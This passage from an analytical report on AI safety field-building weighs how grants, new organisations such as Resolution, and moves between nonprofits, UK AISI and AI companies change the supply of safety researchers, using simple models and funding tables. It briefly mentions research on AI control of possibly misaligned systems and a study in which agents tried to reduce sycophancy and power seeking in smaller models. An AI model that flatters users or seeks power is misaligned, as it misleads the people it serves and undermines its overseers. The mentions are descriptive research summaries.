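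He also credits his earlier research grant, the philanthropic money that Apollo started with, and people who encouraged him, including his MATS mentor, Evan Hubinger. If Apollo needed all of these, adding up its funders' successes would count Apollo several times, as happens with researchers who attend several programmes.

Jesse Hoogland, who had co-founded a health technology company, attended the same MATS cohort and a follow-up programme. He then became executive director of Timaeus, a research group that studies how neural networks develop their abilities during training. On MATS's *Jesse Hoogland* page, he calls the programme "the inflection point" that set him up to become a technical safety researcher. His claim is about his own career and is weaker than Hobbhahn's claim about Apollo, because Timaeus might have found another leader.

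MATS reports that about 10 per cent of its alumni from before 2025 have founded AI safety organisations. There are presumably fewer organisations than founders, because several alumni can found one together. How many researchers these organisations have added to the field depends on what their staff would otherwise be doing.

A new group's effect on the supply of supervision depends on whether its founders were already supervising elsewhere in the field. Suppose three people start a group and each supervises two juniors. The field gains six places if the founders had not supervised anyone before, but no places if each was already supervising two juniors at another safety group. In the second case, the field may lose six places for the first year, while the founders raise money and hire staff instead of supervising. By this measure, Hobbhahn and Hoogland were good founders to back, since neither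 seems to have left a supervisory post at another safety organisation.

However, founders from outside the pool of supervisors tend to have less experience. In the discussion of Kidd's essay, Nanda said he generally recommends founding an organisation only after some time in the field, because founders have to make hard judgements without a mentor. He struggled to think of a successful organisation that had started without at least one highly experienced co-founder. Another commenter asked whether Apollo had one. Kidd pointed to its chief operating officer, who joined soon after it began, but someone else noted that this person had no apparent background in AI safety. Cotra said that Open Philanthropy set a higher bar for funding people to start an organisation than for funding the same people to do something else, because seed grants to younger founders often led to complications.

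One experienced supervisor could join two newcomers instead. If the supervisor leaves two juniors behind and each of the three founders eventually takes on two, the field has a net gain of four places. That is fewer than three outsiders would add, but the group has someone who knows which problems are worth working on.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the organisation behind the LessWrong forum, disagreed that the field needs new organisations in order to grow. He told Kidd that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the nonprofit FAR.AI could absorb large numbers of people, although he thought joining many such employers would do harm. Someone who had spoken to staff at several safety groups was less optimistic about how easily they could expand. Large groups are harder to manage and slower to change direction, which may be why they don't hire more people.

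Bergal, who funds training and similar work at Coefficient Giving, would go further than Hobbhahn in moving people out of existing groups. She thinks many of the marginal hires at places such as Apollo, Redwood Research and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead organisations that bring people into the field, and would do more good there. Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, didn't know how many of them had the ability, but thought those who did should strongly consider it. An employer can probably replace a researcher who supervises nobody. If the person who leaves supervises two juniors, it may lose all three, and a new training programme would then send its graduates into a field with fewer people to take them on. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, also wants more work on bringing people into the field, but suggests researchers do some of it alongside their own projects,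 which would let them keep their juniors.

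## Moves between nonprofits, government institutes and AI companies

In June 2026, researchers from two existing AI safety groups launched Resolution, a nonprofit that looks for principled reasons to trust AI systems far more capable than today's. In July it announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about eleven times the general support the funder gave MIRI between 2016 and 2020. Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) puts the sum at around four times what Elon Musk gave OpenAI when it launched as a nonprofit. Resolution hopes to have 40 to 80 full-time-equivalent staff within two years. If they all did research, they would make up 5 to 11 per cent of a field of 750. But the founders already worked on AI safety, so bringing them together adds nobody to the field unless newcomers fill the jobs they left. Bringing them together could still be worth paying for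 if they do better research together than apart.

### Where the founders came from

Resolution, originally called Sequent, named seven founders in its launch post. Three came from UK AISI and four from the research group Timaeus.

| Founder | Previous post |
|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Chief scientist, UK AISI |
| Jacob Pfau | Alignment Team, UK AISI |
| Alex Holness-Tofts | Alignment Team, UK AISI |
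| Daniel Murfet | Head of research, Timaeus |
| Jesse Hoogland | Executive director, Timaeus |
| Stan van Wingerden | Timaeus |
| Marco Cozzi | Timaeus |

More researchers from both groups joined them. Murfet comes closest to being new to the field, since he gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment, but he did that before Resolution existed.

Timaeus contributed so many of its leaders that the launch looks more like a merger than ordinary recruitment. If all its staff transfer and Timaeus closes, it leaves no vacancies to fill and the total number of researchers stays the same. If Timaeus continues, it has to find new leaders among the few senior researchers whom other groups also want to hire.

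### What the UK AI Security Institute lost

In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, so UK AISI would probably have lost him even if nobody had funded Resolution. The grant's effect in his case is the difference between his work at Resolution and whatever else he would have done in California, such as working for an AI company. But some of Resolution's researchers work from London and might have stayed at UK AISI if Resolution had not existed.

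When Irving joined UK AISI, about 80 per cent of his technical advising was on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end of his time there, about 20 per cent was on alignment and the rest was spread across most of the institute's research teams. At Resolution he will concentrate on alignment. His move leaves the number of safety researchers unchanged, but alignment research gains most of a full-time person and UK AISI's other teams lose an adviser.

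Some of that advice was valuable because Irving gave it from inside a government. In his first few days, UK AISI asked him to check the technical details of the Seoul Commitments, safety promises that AI companies made in 2024. Officials are less likely to ask the head of a Berkeley nonprofit to do this. Irving said he would continue to advise UK AISI, so it hasn't lost all of his help.

The other departures may have been a greater loss to the field. The Alignment Team ran the Alignment Project, and Holness-Tofts led its strategy and operations, according to MATS's profile page *Alex Holness-Tofts*. A second round of grants in 2026 became unlikely, though there is no public evidence that the departures are the reason. If they are, the field may have lost more research than the people who left could have done themselves.

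UK AISI is large enough to survive the loss. It has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, according to its *About* page. In October 2026 it was inviting expressions of interest from potential research directors and looking for someone to lead alignment work on the risks from AI agents, as well as researchers for an alignment group within its Red Team. *Expression of Interest- Red Team* describes that group's work as detecting and understanding misalignment in frontier systems. This keeps alignment research going at UK AISI, but testing models that companies have already built is different from the theoretical work that Irving's team did on how to train safe ones.

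These advertisements are weak evidence that UK AISI is replacing the people it lost, because it might have wanted the extra staff anyway. It doesn't seem to have named a new chief scientist, and the appointments it has announced were in management. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) reported a new director, Henry de Zoete, and a new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell. In September the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) announced a new role for Leung, who had been chief technology officer. UK AISI also lost a manager, strategy lead Brigit Goebelbecker, when the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) chose her as its first chief executive from October.

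Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with bringing top technical talent into government even though it pays less than the private sector. If they are right, the institute can probably replace most of the researchers who left. A chief scientist is harder to find, and Irving used his farewell post to invite experienced research directors to take over his job.

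### When a move improves the research

A move can be worthwhile even if the number of researchers stays the same. Suppose that a researcher's work is worth a at the old employer and b at the new one. A newcomer may fill the old post and do work worth r, and the researcher's former colleagues may get less done without them, a loss of s. Then

gain to the field = b − a + r − s

Suppose Leila leaves a government institute for a nonprofit with much more computing power, which raises the value of her work from 1 to 1.5. If the institute leaves her post empty and her former colleagues' work doesn't suffer, the field gains the equivalent of half a researcher. If five former colleagues relied on her and each now gets a tenth less done, the gain disappears. If the institute also replaces her with a newcomer to the field whose work is worth 0.6, the field gains 0.6 overall. If it hires from another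 safety group instead, one has to repeat the calculation for that group.

Resolution's case for merging is mostly an argument that b is much larger than a. It expects research in one area to help solve problems in others. Timaeus's methods might identify the points in training at which developers can most influence a model's behaviour, but not what behaviour they should aim for. UK AISI's team worked on scalable oversight (ways for people to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves), which could help with that choice. Resolution argues that separate organisations sharing ideas every six months would get very few chances to do so before superintelligence arrives. Over three years they would have six, while colleagues meeting weekly would have about 150.

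The two teams had already worked together, however, and Resolution cites that experience as one of its main reasons for merging. They could evidently collaborate without a common employer, so the merger should get credit only for what it adds to that collaboration. The merger also can't put everyone in one building, since some researchers work remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere.

The argument from computing power is better. Resolution wants experienced researchers to direct AI agents that run experiments and do mathematics, which takes engineers and a lot of computing power. It also expects AI companies to withhold their newest models from groups without strong security, and one large organisation can spread the cost of security over many projects. Buying computing power doesn't take a researcher away from anyone. But Resolution isn't confident that it can automate enough of the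 research in time, because AI systems still make mistakes that only someone with good research judgement would notice.

*Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* announced a later group of recruits, who are joining partly in the hope that AI will speed up their work, though the post's author was unsure how much it would help. The post refers readers to *Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant wrote at MIRI, for the motivation behind the team's research. The agenda therefore has an institutional home again, after MIRI's leaders gave up on it in 2024. If the new team's members would have continued without Resolution, as Demski intended to do when he left MIRI, the grant adds no researchers to this area, but it could still save them time applying for funding.

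### What the grant rewards

Resolution can count on $108 million of the grant, and the other $52 million depends on "a combination of hiring success and compute needs", according to its *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. Neither Resolution nor Coefficient Giving has published a definition of hiring success or said that recruits should be new to the field. Under the published terms, hiring a researcher from Redwood could help secure the $52 million as much as hiring a mathematician who has never worked on AI.

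Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* presents the grant as a big bet on Irving and rigorous alignment research, not as a way to bring people into the field. It also reports more promising projects than people to work on them. If people are that scarce, much of what Resolution spends on salaries will go to people other safety groups also want.

Resolution says in its launch post that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams is one of the bottlenecks to spending money in the field, and acknowledges that it may worsen this shortage by recruiting the same people. It doesn't plan to hire anyone who still needs substantial mentorship, and it accepts that this could reduce opportunities for younger researchers. If a researcher who supervises juniors elsewhere moves to Resolution, those juniors may therefore lose their supervisor and be unable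 to follow.

How much an organisation adds to the field depends greatly on where its staff come from. Suppose, as a rough example, that Resolution employs 60 researchers, 20 of them new to the problem and 40 from other safety groups. If the 40 become 20 per cent more productive, that is equivalent to eight extra researchers, for a total gain of 28. If newcomers also fill half of the 40 vacated posts, the field gains another 20 people, though less experienced ones. But if nobody fills the vacancies, and ten of the 40 each leave behind two juniors who then drop out for lack of supervision, the total gain falls from 28 to eight.

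Resolution hopes to limit the damage by working with organisations that focus on training, and by sharing its tools with them where security allows. It can also pass on some of the grant to outside researchers, but says its budget for this is small. Its best chance of enlarging the field is probably to recruit experienced theorists from mathematics and computer science, as Timaeus did with Murfet. Coefficient Giving has made a much smaller grant mainly for that purpose, giving an initial $10 million to help the Fields Medallist Jacob Tsimerman set up an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

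The funder could easily find out how much of Resolution's growth comes from other safety groups. It could ask where each recruit worked before and, a year later, whether the old employer had filled the post and with whom. It could then release the conditional money more readily for hires from outside the field, or for moves that left no junior researcher without a supervisor.

### Pay across the field

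Resolution pays well above what nonprofits and universities normally pay, but does not try to match the shares that AI companies give their staff. Coefficient Giving also encourages its other grantees to consider higher salaries to compete for top talent. Higher pay can keep people who would otherwise leave for a technology company, but it means a small group with a fixed salary budget can employ fewer people.

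A funder can prevent this by giving the nonprofit more money, and Coefficient Giving has a lot to give. It committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, about six times the 2024 figure. At the growth rate McAleese found, the number of technical researchers would have risen by less than half over the same two years. This funder's money therefore seems to be growing much faster than the number of people it could pay. Researchers' pay cannot have risen nearly as fast as the funding, because some of the money goes to computing and work outside technical research, and many grants last several years.

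Nobody seems to have published a careful comparison of what the same safety researcher would earn at a government institute, a nonprofit and an AI company. Company shares make the comparison difficult because their value can change enormously between when someone joins and when they can sell. Shares could also help nonprofits recruit, because Anthropic employees who have sold theirs may care much less about a lower salary.

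### Safety staff at the AI companies

Leading AI companies employ few safety researchers for their size. In March 2026, Olson suggested that the people focused on making AI safe might fit on a single transatlantic flight, or a few hundred at most. She compared spending on their jobs to a rounding error beside the money spent making AI systems more powerful. McAleese's figures for Anthropic and Google DeepMind are similarly small, totalling 70 full-time equivalents. All these figures depend on who counts as a safety researcher, since an engineer who makes a chatbot refuse dangerous requests may appear in one list but not another.

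With teams this small, a few departures can matter. BISI's *Resignation of Mrinank Sharma from Anthropic and the Future of AI Safety* describes the February 2026 resignation of the head of Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team. A single resignation doesn't show how often safety staff leave, and it isn't necessarily a loss to the field, because the company may find a good successor and the person who left may continue similar work elsewhere.

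Coefficient Giving thinks that many people, especially staff at frontier AI companies, could do more good by leaving to start their own projects, and it launched Project Tailwind to find and fund such founders. Donors have a good reason to recruit from these companies, because the companies can afford to fill a vacancy without philanthropic money. If a founder comes from a product team, the field gains a person whether or not the company hires a replacement. If the founder comes from a safety team, the company may fill the post by outbidding a nonprofit, which then has a vacancy it can't afford to fill.

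### Fellows who take another fellowship

People start moving within the field before they have permanent jobs. Clay's dataset contains 647 alumni of fellowships in technical safety, governance and journalism. Eighty of them (12.4 per cent) had done another fellowship before the one he was studying, and 72 (11.1 per cent) did one afterwards. Altogether, 139 people had done at least one other fellowship, so 13 did one both before and after.

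Some fellowships send more people on to other fellowships than they receive from them, while others do the reverse. Among ERA fellowship alumni, 9.5 per cent had done an earlier fellowship and 20.2 per cent did a later one. For MATS, the figures were 15.1 and 6.9 per cent. An ERA fellow who goes on to MATS may learn a lot there, but MATS has not brought a new person into the field.

The true rates could be higher or lower, because Clay worked from LinkedIn profiles and estimated that he had found between a third and half of all alumni. A commenter noted that he had 218 people from MATS, while the programme claimed 446, and suggested that people who had left the field might no longer mention the programme. People may also omit less prestigious fellowships from their profiles, which would make repeated participation look rarer than it is.

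### Whether safety researchers should work inside AI companies

The argument for company posts is mainly about access. Open Philanthropy thought in 2016 that safety research does best close to the leading labs, and Irving held a similar view when he left Google DeepMind for UK AISI. He thought he was giving up technical safety research to advise on policy, because most of the safety work he wanted to do fitted better inside a company. In *Reflections on AISI* he calls this view "a bad take". He still thinks some research is easiest at a company, such as experiments that need reinforcement learning at full scale or full access to the internals of the newest models. But he thinks company researchers too easily come to see this research as the part of safety work that matters.

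Irving was about to start a nonprofit when he wrote this, so he had a reason to value independent research, but he had also worked both inside and outside AI companies. His example is UK AISI's research on AI control, which aims to keep systems safe even if they are misaligned. When that research began, no AI company had such defences in place, so UK AISI's researchers had to invent defences and then try to defeat them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since begun to monitor their systems for signs of trouble. Outsiders were therefore able to study the problem before companies had defences to test, though this doesn't show that the companies got the idea from UK AISI.

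Resolution's launch post also makes a good argument for the other side. It says that none of the nonprofits working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the largest scale. A researcher at Anthropic who finds a better training method can ask colleagues to try it on the next model, while Resolution would have to persuade a company to use it. Its founders accept that joining a company would also have solved their problems with security and access to models.

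They chose to stay outside partly because "we might need to yell". If their research turns up only obstacles, they want to be free to say publicly that alignment is not ready. An AI company employee who raises the alarm can lose their job and unvested shares. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, welcomes Resolution for much the same reason, even though he co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies it might have to criticise.

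Researchers who aren't on a company's payroll still aren't completely independent. UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and relies on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. Resolution can criticise these companies more easily than an Anthropic employee can, but it will need access to their newest systems, and an angry company could refuse it. Resolution also begins with Coefficient Giving as its only funder.

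Another objection to company posts is that safety research there can speed up the development of dangerous AI. At OpenAI and DeepMind, for example, Irving helped establish reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. It became the main technique for getting models to behave as their developers intend, but it also made them far more useful as products, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. Someone who thinks ChatGPT dangerously accelerated competition between AI companies could reasonably doubt whether this research made the world safer. On that view, b in the formula for moves would be negative, and the field would do better if the researcher stayed where they were.

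Working at a nonprofit doesn't remove this risk. Resolution plans to publish its research openly and quickly after checking it for harmful uses, and AI companies can read what it publishes. The risk depends more on the research than on who pays for it, although a company can use its own employees' work commercially sooner and ask them to help with a product.

The objection applies most clearly to people who train in AI safety and then do other work for these companies. Clay's rough estimate is that 4.5 per cent of fellowship alumni work at frontier AI companies outside the safety teams, or about 29 people if the figure covers his whole dataset. Many of them would probably have taken such jobs without a fellowship. But if fellowships bring people into the field as rarely as BlueDot's course seemed to, steering even a few people into building more powerful AI could offset much of the gain.

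## Diversity of approaches and of people

A grant that only moves a researcher from one safety group to another can still do good if it sustains an approach that almost nobody else is pursuing. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI's unusual outlook as one reason for the 2016 grant, separately from its claim about numbers. Philosophers of science have studied this kind of argument with simple models that help show when it works.

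### The tenth researcher

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. Everyone agrees that X-ray photographs are more likely to reveal it than guesswork and model-building, so every chemist uses X-rays. They never find the structure, because only model-building would have worked. Each chemist made a sensible choice, but the group would have done better if some had tried model-building.

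In one version of the model, a method's chance of success with n people working on it is

P(n) = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

where p is its chance with unlimited researchers and k measures how much difference each extra person makes. Every new researcher adds less than the one before. Kitcher also assumes that at most one method can succeed, so the group's overall chance is the sum of the two.

Suppose a field has ten researchers, p is 60 per cent for method A and 20 per cent for method B, and k is 0.2. Someone working alone would have an 11 per cent chance of success with A and a 4 per cent chance with B. But if nine people already use A, the tenth would raise A's chance of success by only 1.8 percentage points, compared with 3.6 points for B if they used that instead.

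| Researchers on A and B | Chance that A succeeds | Chance that B succeeds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 51.9% | 0% | 51.9% |
| 9 and 1 | 50.1% | 3.6% | 53.7% |
| 8 and 2 | 47.9% | 6.6% | 54.5% |
| 7 and 3 | 45.2% | 9.0% | 54.2% |

The tenth researcher does twice as much good on the less promising method as on the more promising one, and the best split is eight on the more promising method and two on the other. Kitcher held the number of researchers fixed, which he thought unrealistic. This simplification is useful to a donor because it isolates what the field gains when existing researchers move and nobody new joins.

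Researchers might spread out without a donor's help. Kitcher showed that scientists who only want to win a prize will sometimes leave a crowded method for one that nobody is using. In the example, each of the ten people on A has a 5.2 per cent chance of being the one to succeed, and anyone who switched to B would have only a 3.6 per cent chance, so nobody moves unless someone pays them to. With 16 people on A, someone would switch without being paid. On this model, a donor's support for a second approach matters most while a field is small, as AI safety was in 2016.

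Researchers can avoid crowding into the same work only if they know what others are doing. In *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, Muldoon and Weisberg (2011) simulated 500 scientists choosing between two equally valuable projects, the harder of which needed more people. When the scientists could see what everyone else was working on, they divided themselves well. When each could see only about half as far, most chose the easier project, and with a still shorter range nobody worked on the harder one. A funder that keeps track of the whole field can therefore notice gaps that individual researchers miss.

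### When the argument fails

An approach may be neglected for good reason. In the example, the tenth researcher does more good on B only if B would have more than about a 10 per cent chance of success with unlimited researchers. Kitcher was glad that a few chemists kept working on the phlogiston theory of burning after most had abandoned it, and that a few geologists kept working on continental drift in the 1920s and 1930s, though only the geologists turned out to be right. Funders have to guess whether a minority is right, and most of Open Philanthropy's reviewers thought poorly of MIRI's research.

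The argument is strongest for an approach that could work where the popular ones fail. Being unusual isn't enough. If A and B could each succeed independently, the tenth researcher would add about 1.8 points on either, and B would often succeed when A had already solved the problem. MIRI could make this case because it expected standard methods to fail and was looking for mathematical foundations that might not share their weaknesses, though its reviewers doubted that these foundations were relevant.

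Some approaches achieve little until several people work on them, as in Kitcher's second version of the model. Suppose each method needs ten people to reach its full potential. In a field of ten, the tenth person adds 1.7 points on A but only 0.6 as the sole researcher on B, so everyone should use A. In a field of 20, ten people on each method would give an 80 per cent chance of success, compared with 60 per cent if all 20 used A. But one person who switched alone would achieve almost nothing. Kitcher's remedy is for people to move together, as when the head of a laboratory changes direction and the students follow. A grant to an organisation can pay for such a move, which is an advantage over grants to individuals.

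Open Philanthropy feared that MIRI's manner put other researchers off. In the example, losing two researchers this way would outweigh the benefit of adding one. With nine people on A and nobody on B, the field has a 50.1 per cent chance of success. A grant that adds one person on B raises this to 53.7 per cent. If that person's behaviour drives away one of the nine, the chance falls to 51.5 per cent, and if it drives away two, the chance falls to 48.8 per cent, which is lower than before the grant.

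The diversity argument also depends on what would have happened without the grant. If MIRI would have used its reserves to continue the same research, or its researchers would have continued it independently, the grant did not preserve the approach.

### Research areas and agendas

McAleese's 2025 dataset assigns each organisation to one research area. The corrected version counts Apart Research only once, at 30 FTEs. In that version, the organisations still active have 604 FTEs, divided by area as follows.

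| Research area | FTEs | Share of the field |
|---|---|---|
| Miscellaneous, mostly experimental | 190 | 31% |
| Interpretability | 122 | 20% |
| Evaluations | 100 | 17% |
| Safety of language models | 82 | 14% |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 | 5% |
| AI security | 21 | 3% |
| AI control | 11 | 2% |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 | 2% |
| Interdisciplinary | 10 | 2% |
| Agent foundations | 8 | 1% |
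| Seven smaller areas | 20 | 3% |

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside an AI model, and evaluations are tests of what a model can or will do. The figures are rough because each large employer has only one label. For example, all 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, and all 30 of Google DeepMind's count as miscellaneous.

Agent foundations, MIRI's original mathematical programme, had ten of the 108 FTEs in the same dataset in 2016, or 9 per cent. The true share was probably higher, because the total for 2016 is too high. McAleese's earlier *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) also put MIRI at ten, out of 277, or just under 4 per cent. By 2025 the share was 1.3 per cent. The number of people hardly changed while the rest of the field grew. If the ten people the dataset lists at MIRI all continued this work independently after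 2024, the share in 2025 was nearer 3 per cent. Resolution's new team has since added to it.

A more detailed map, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*, sorts a year of papers and posts into more than 70 research agendas. It lists roughly 770 entries by agenda, some of them more than once. The largest agenda, attempts to provoke bad behaviour in current models, has 57 entries. Sparse coding, a method of breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, has 44. Agent foundations and two closely related agendas have 20 between them, ten of which are in agent foundations, or between 2 and 3 per cent of the total. The four largest agendas account for only about a fifth of the entries, so the field doesn't look narrow by this measure.

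However, the review would miss a neglected approach in its early stages, because its compilers spent about two hours on each entry and admit that they mostly capture work on problems that are already clear enough to write a paper about. A reader whose company's research appears in the entry on neglected approaches also reported that the entry's titles were invented, although the links were correct.

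The review estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff at AI companies adjust models' behaviour after initial training. Most of these people are missing from McAleese's table. If they count as safety researchers, the field is almost twice as large and far more concentrated on one approach.

Much also depends on how broadly one defines the field. Research on AI ethics, which covers harms such as discrimination, overlaps with AI safety but has mostly different authors. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) reports that the best-connected 1 per cent of authors lie on 58 per cent of the shortest paths between the two communities. Someone who could work in both might bring in more new ideas than another specialist in either.

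### A few large funders

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues that a dominant funder's blind spots become the whole field's. He has sat in strategy meetings where people asked "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" An organisation that asks this may drop an unusual idea before any funder sees it. Lewars believes that people who judge independently in separate organisations are less likely to share a mistake than the same people in one office. He acknowledges that he would benefit if donors took his advice, because he advises wealthy donors and manages a fund.

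He estimates that Coefficient Giving spends at least ten times as much on AI safety as almost any other funder. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) gives rough figures for the four largest funders, which include spending on policy as well as technical work.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
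| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving's share of the four funders' total falls from 82 per cent in 2025 to 59 per cent in 2026, even though its giving more than doubles. The forecast for Longview is especially uncertain because it doubles the amount given in the first half of the year.

Smaller funders also have different priorities. According to the bulletin, Macroscopic favours work on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between them, while Schmidt Sciences focuses on academic research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes money from the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, is particularly interested in ways to restrict AI. The Long-Term Future Fund makes small grants to individuals, which an independent theorist might need, but it was changing its leadership in 2026 and warned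 of delays.

Bradley Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. These could make the field less dependent on Coefficient Giving, but their money would still come from AI companies. Austin Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have much of their wealth in AI. A fall in AI share prices could therefore reduce the wealth of most of the field's funders at once. Lewars concedes that new foundations may also hire their staff from the old ones, and they may inherit the old foundations' opinions as a result.

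More funders would also make it more likely that somebody backs a harmful project. If each of five independent funders has a 10 per cent chance of approving it, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one will. A good idea that most funders would dismiss also becomes more likely to get funded, for the same reason. Whether having more funders is better overall depends on how much harm a bad grant can do, and for most theoretical research the main risk is probably wasted money.

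### Mentors, employers and reviewers

MATS chooses its mentors first and then selects fellows to suit the mentors' projects. This makes sense when mentors' time is scarce, but it means a newcomer with an original idea needs a mentor who already shares it. In the winter of 2023–24, 52 per cent of fellows' final presentations involved interpretability. MATS recognised that a programme with about 60 fellows could accidentally steer a field it estimated at roughly 500 technical researchers.

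MATS had tried to prevent this by choosing mentors as a "diverse portfolio of research bets". It considered whether an agenda might lead to a completely new approach, and whether the mentor could easily find students elsewhere. The mentors that winter included Vanessa Kosoy, who works on a mathematical theory of agents. MATS also planned to reduce the share of interpretability and to set up an advisory board for choosing mentors. Interpretability was therefore fashionable enough to dominate the programme even though MATS was deliberately seeking variety.

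Employers add to the pressure to work on existing agendas. In MATS's interviews in late 2025, technical organisations strongly preferred people who could quickly run experiments on an existing agenda, whom MATS calls "Iterators". It calls people who create new lines of research "Connectors". Most safety organisations begin with one Connector, and nearly everyone they hire after that is an Iterator. A majority of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI takes over routine experiments. But a fellow who acts on this forecast may find that few employers are hiring Connectors yet.

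Peer review may also favour familiar work. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that researchers use "alignment" for several aims, and recommends that conferences separate these and choose reviewers accordingly. In 2016, few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's papers, which suggests that such reviewers can be hard to find for the most unusual work.

AI systems that do alignment research also tend to follow the existing literature. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in smaller models. For sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong, 98 per cent of the methods they proposed were versions of one technique. For power seeking, 95 per cent belonged to one family of methods.

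This convergence did little visible harm. The agents' scores kept rising while the variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly. Across the ten problems, a wider range of ideas was not associated with better results. When Chen and colleagues accepted only novel methods for two of the problems, scores on the main tests were as good or better. In a separate behavioural test, the novel method did much better on power seeking and worse on sycophancy.

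These results weaken the case for paying someone to try another variation on a problem that has good tests, since an agent costs about $4 an hour. They are much less relevant to MIRI's kind of research. Chen and colleagues chose problems whose solutions a computer can score, and they caution that the results may not extend to open-ended work, where it is hard to tell whether an idea has succeeded.

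### Who the newcomers are

MATS published unusually detailed figures on the education of its winter 2023–24 fellows. About 28 per cent had or were studying for a PhD, another 30 per cent had or were studying for a master's, 38 per cent had at most a bachelor's degree or were still at college, and 3 per cent had no college education. Almost half were students.

MATS told applicants that it ideally wanted postgraduate research experience in a subject such as computer science, mathematics or physics, although engineering experience was enough for some mentors. It also gave some applicants for experimental projects a programming test. Forty per cent of accepted fellows had a perfect score, compared with 15 per cent of applicants, and MATS planned to use the test more widely. Testing programming skill is reasonable for people who will run experiments, but the test would not identify a good economist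 or philosopher.

Some programmes deliberately look for such people. PIBBSS runs a fellowship for researchers from fields such as biology and the social sciences. McAleese's interdisciplinary category consists of PIBBSS and a Prague group that studies complex systems, each with five FTEs. The Alignment Project's grant to two economists is a more expensive way to bring in another discipline.

Geography also limits who can enter the field. Of the 63 MATS fellows that winter, 58 spent at least part of the programme in Berkeley, which is hard for anyone who has a family elsewhere or can't get a visa. ML4Good's bootcamps in Europe and the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator, a part-time programme in the Asia-Pacific region, offer alternatives. But most of the organisations in McAleese's table that could employ their graduates are in the United States or Britain. LawZero in Montreal, Yang's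 group in Beijing and two groups in Prague together have 30 FTEs, about 5 per cent of the total. The table leaves out most Chinese research, so the field is more international than these figures suggest.

Nobody seems to have published a breakdown of the whole field by gender or nationality. The Alignment Project received applications from 42 countries, which shows that interest is widespread, but that count doesn't show who received the money.

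### Whether different people bring different ideas

A group of people from different backgrounds does not necessarily have different ideas. Five fellows from five countries who all join the same interpretability mentor will probably all do interpretability. Two logicians from the same department may also disagree fundamentally. MIRI's contribution in 2016 was its ideas, and Open Philanthropy's argument did not depend on who worked there.

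A contribution to the *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* challenges the assumption, often made, that demographic diversity helps research only when it widens the range of methods, questions and background assumptions. That assumption could lead institutions to limit their efforts. Other reasons to widen recruitment include fairness and the good researchers a programme will miss if it overlooks half the world. The second reason may matter more to a donor who wants more people in the field.

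No study seems to have tested whether AI safety researchers from more diverse backgrounds pursue more diverse approaches. Some individual cases suggest a link. Murfet, for example, came from pure mathematics and helped develop an approach to interpretability that draws on it. MATS could look for a pattern by comparing the projects of fellows who had the same mentor but came from different disciplines or countries. If their projects were equally conventional, wider recruitment alone would not give the field a wider range of approaches, and MATS would also have to change which mentors it chose or how much freedom they gave their fellows.
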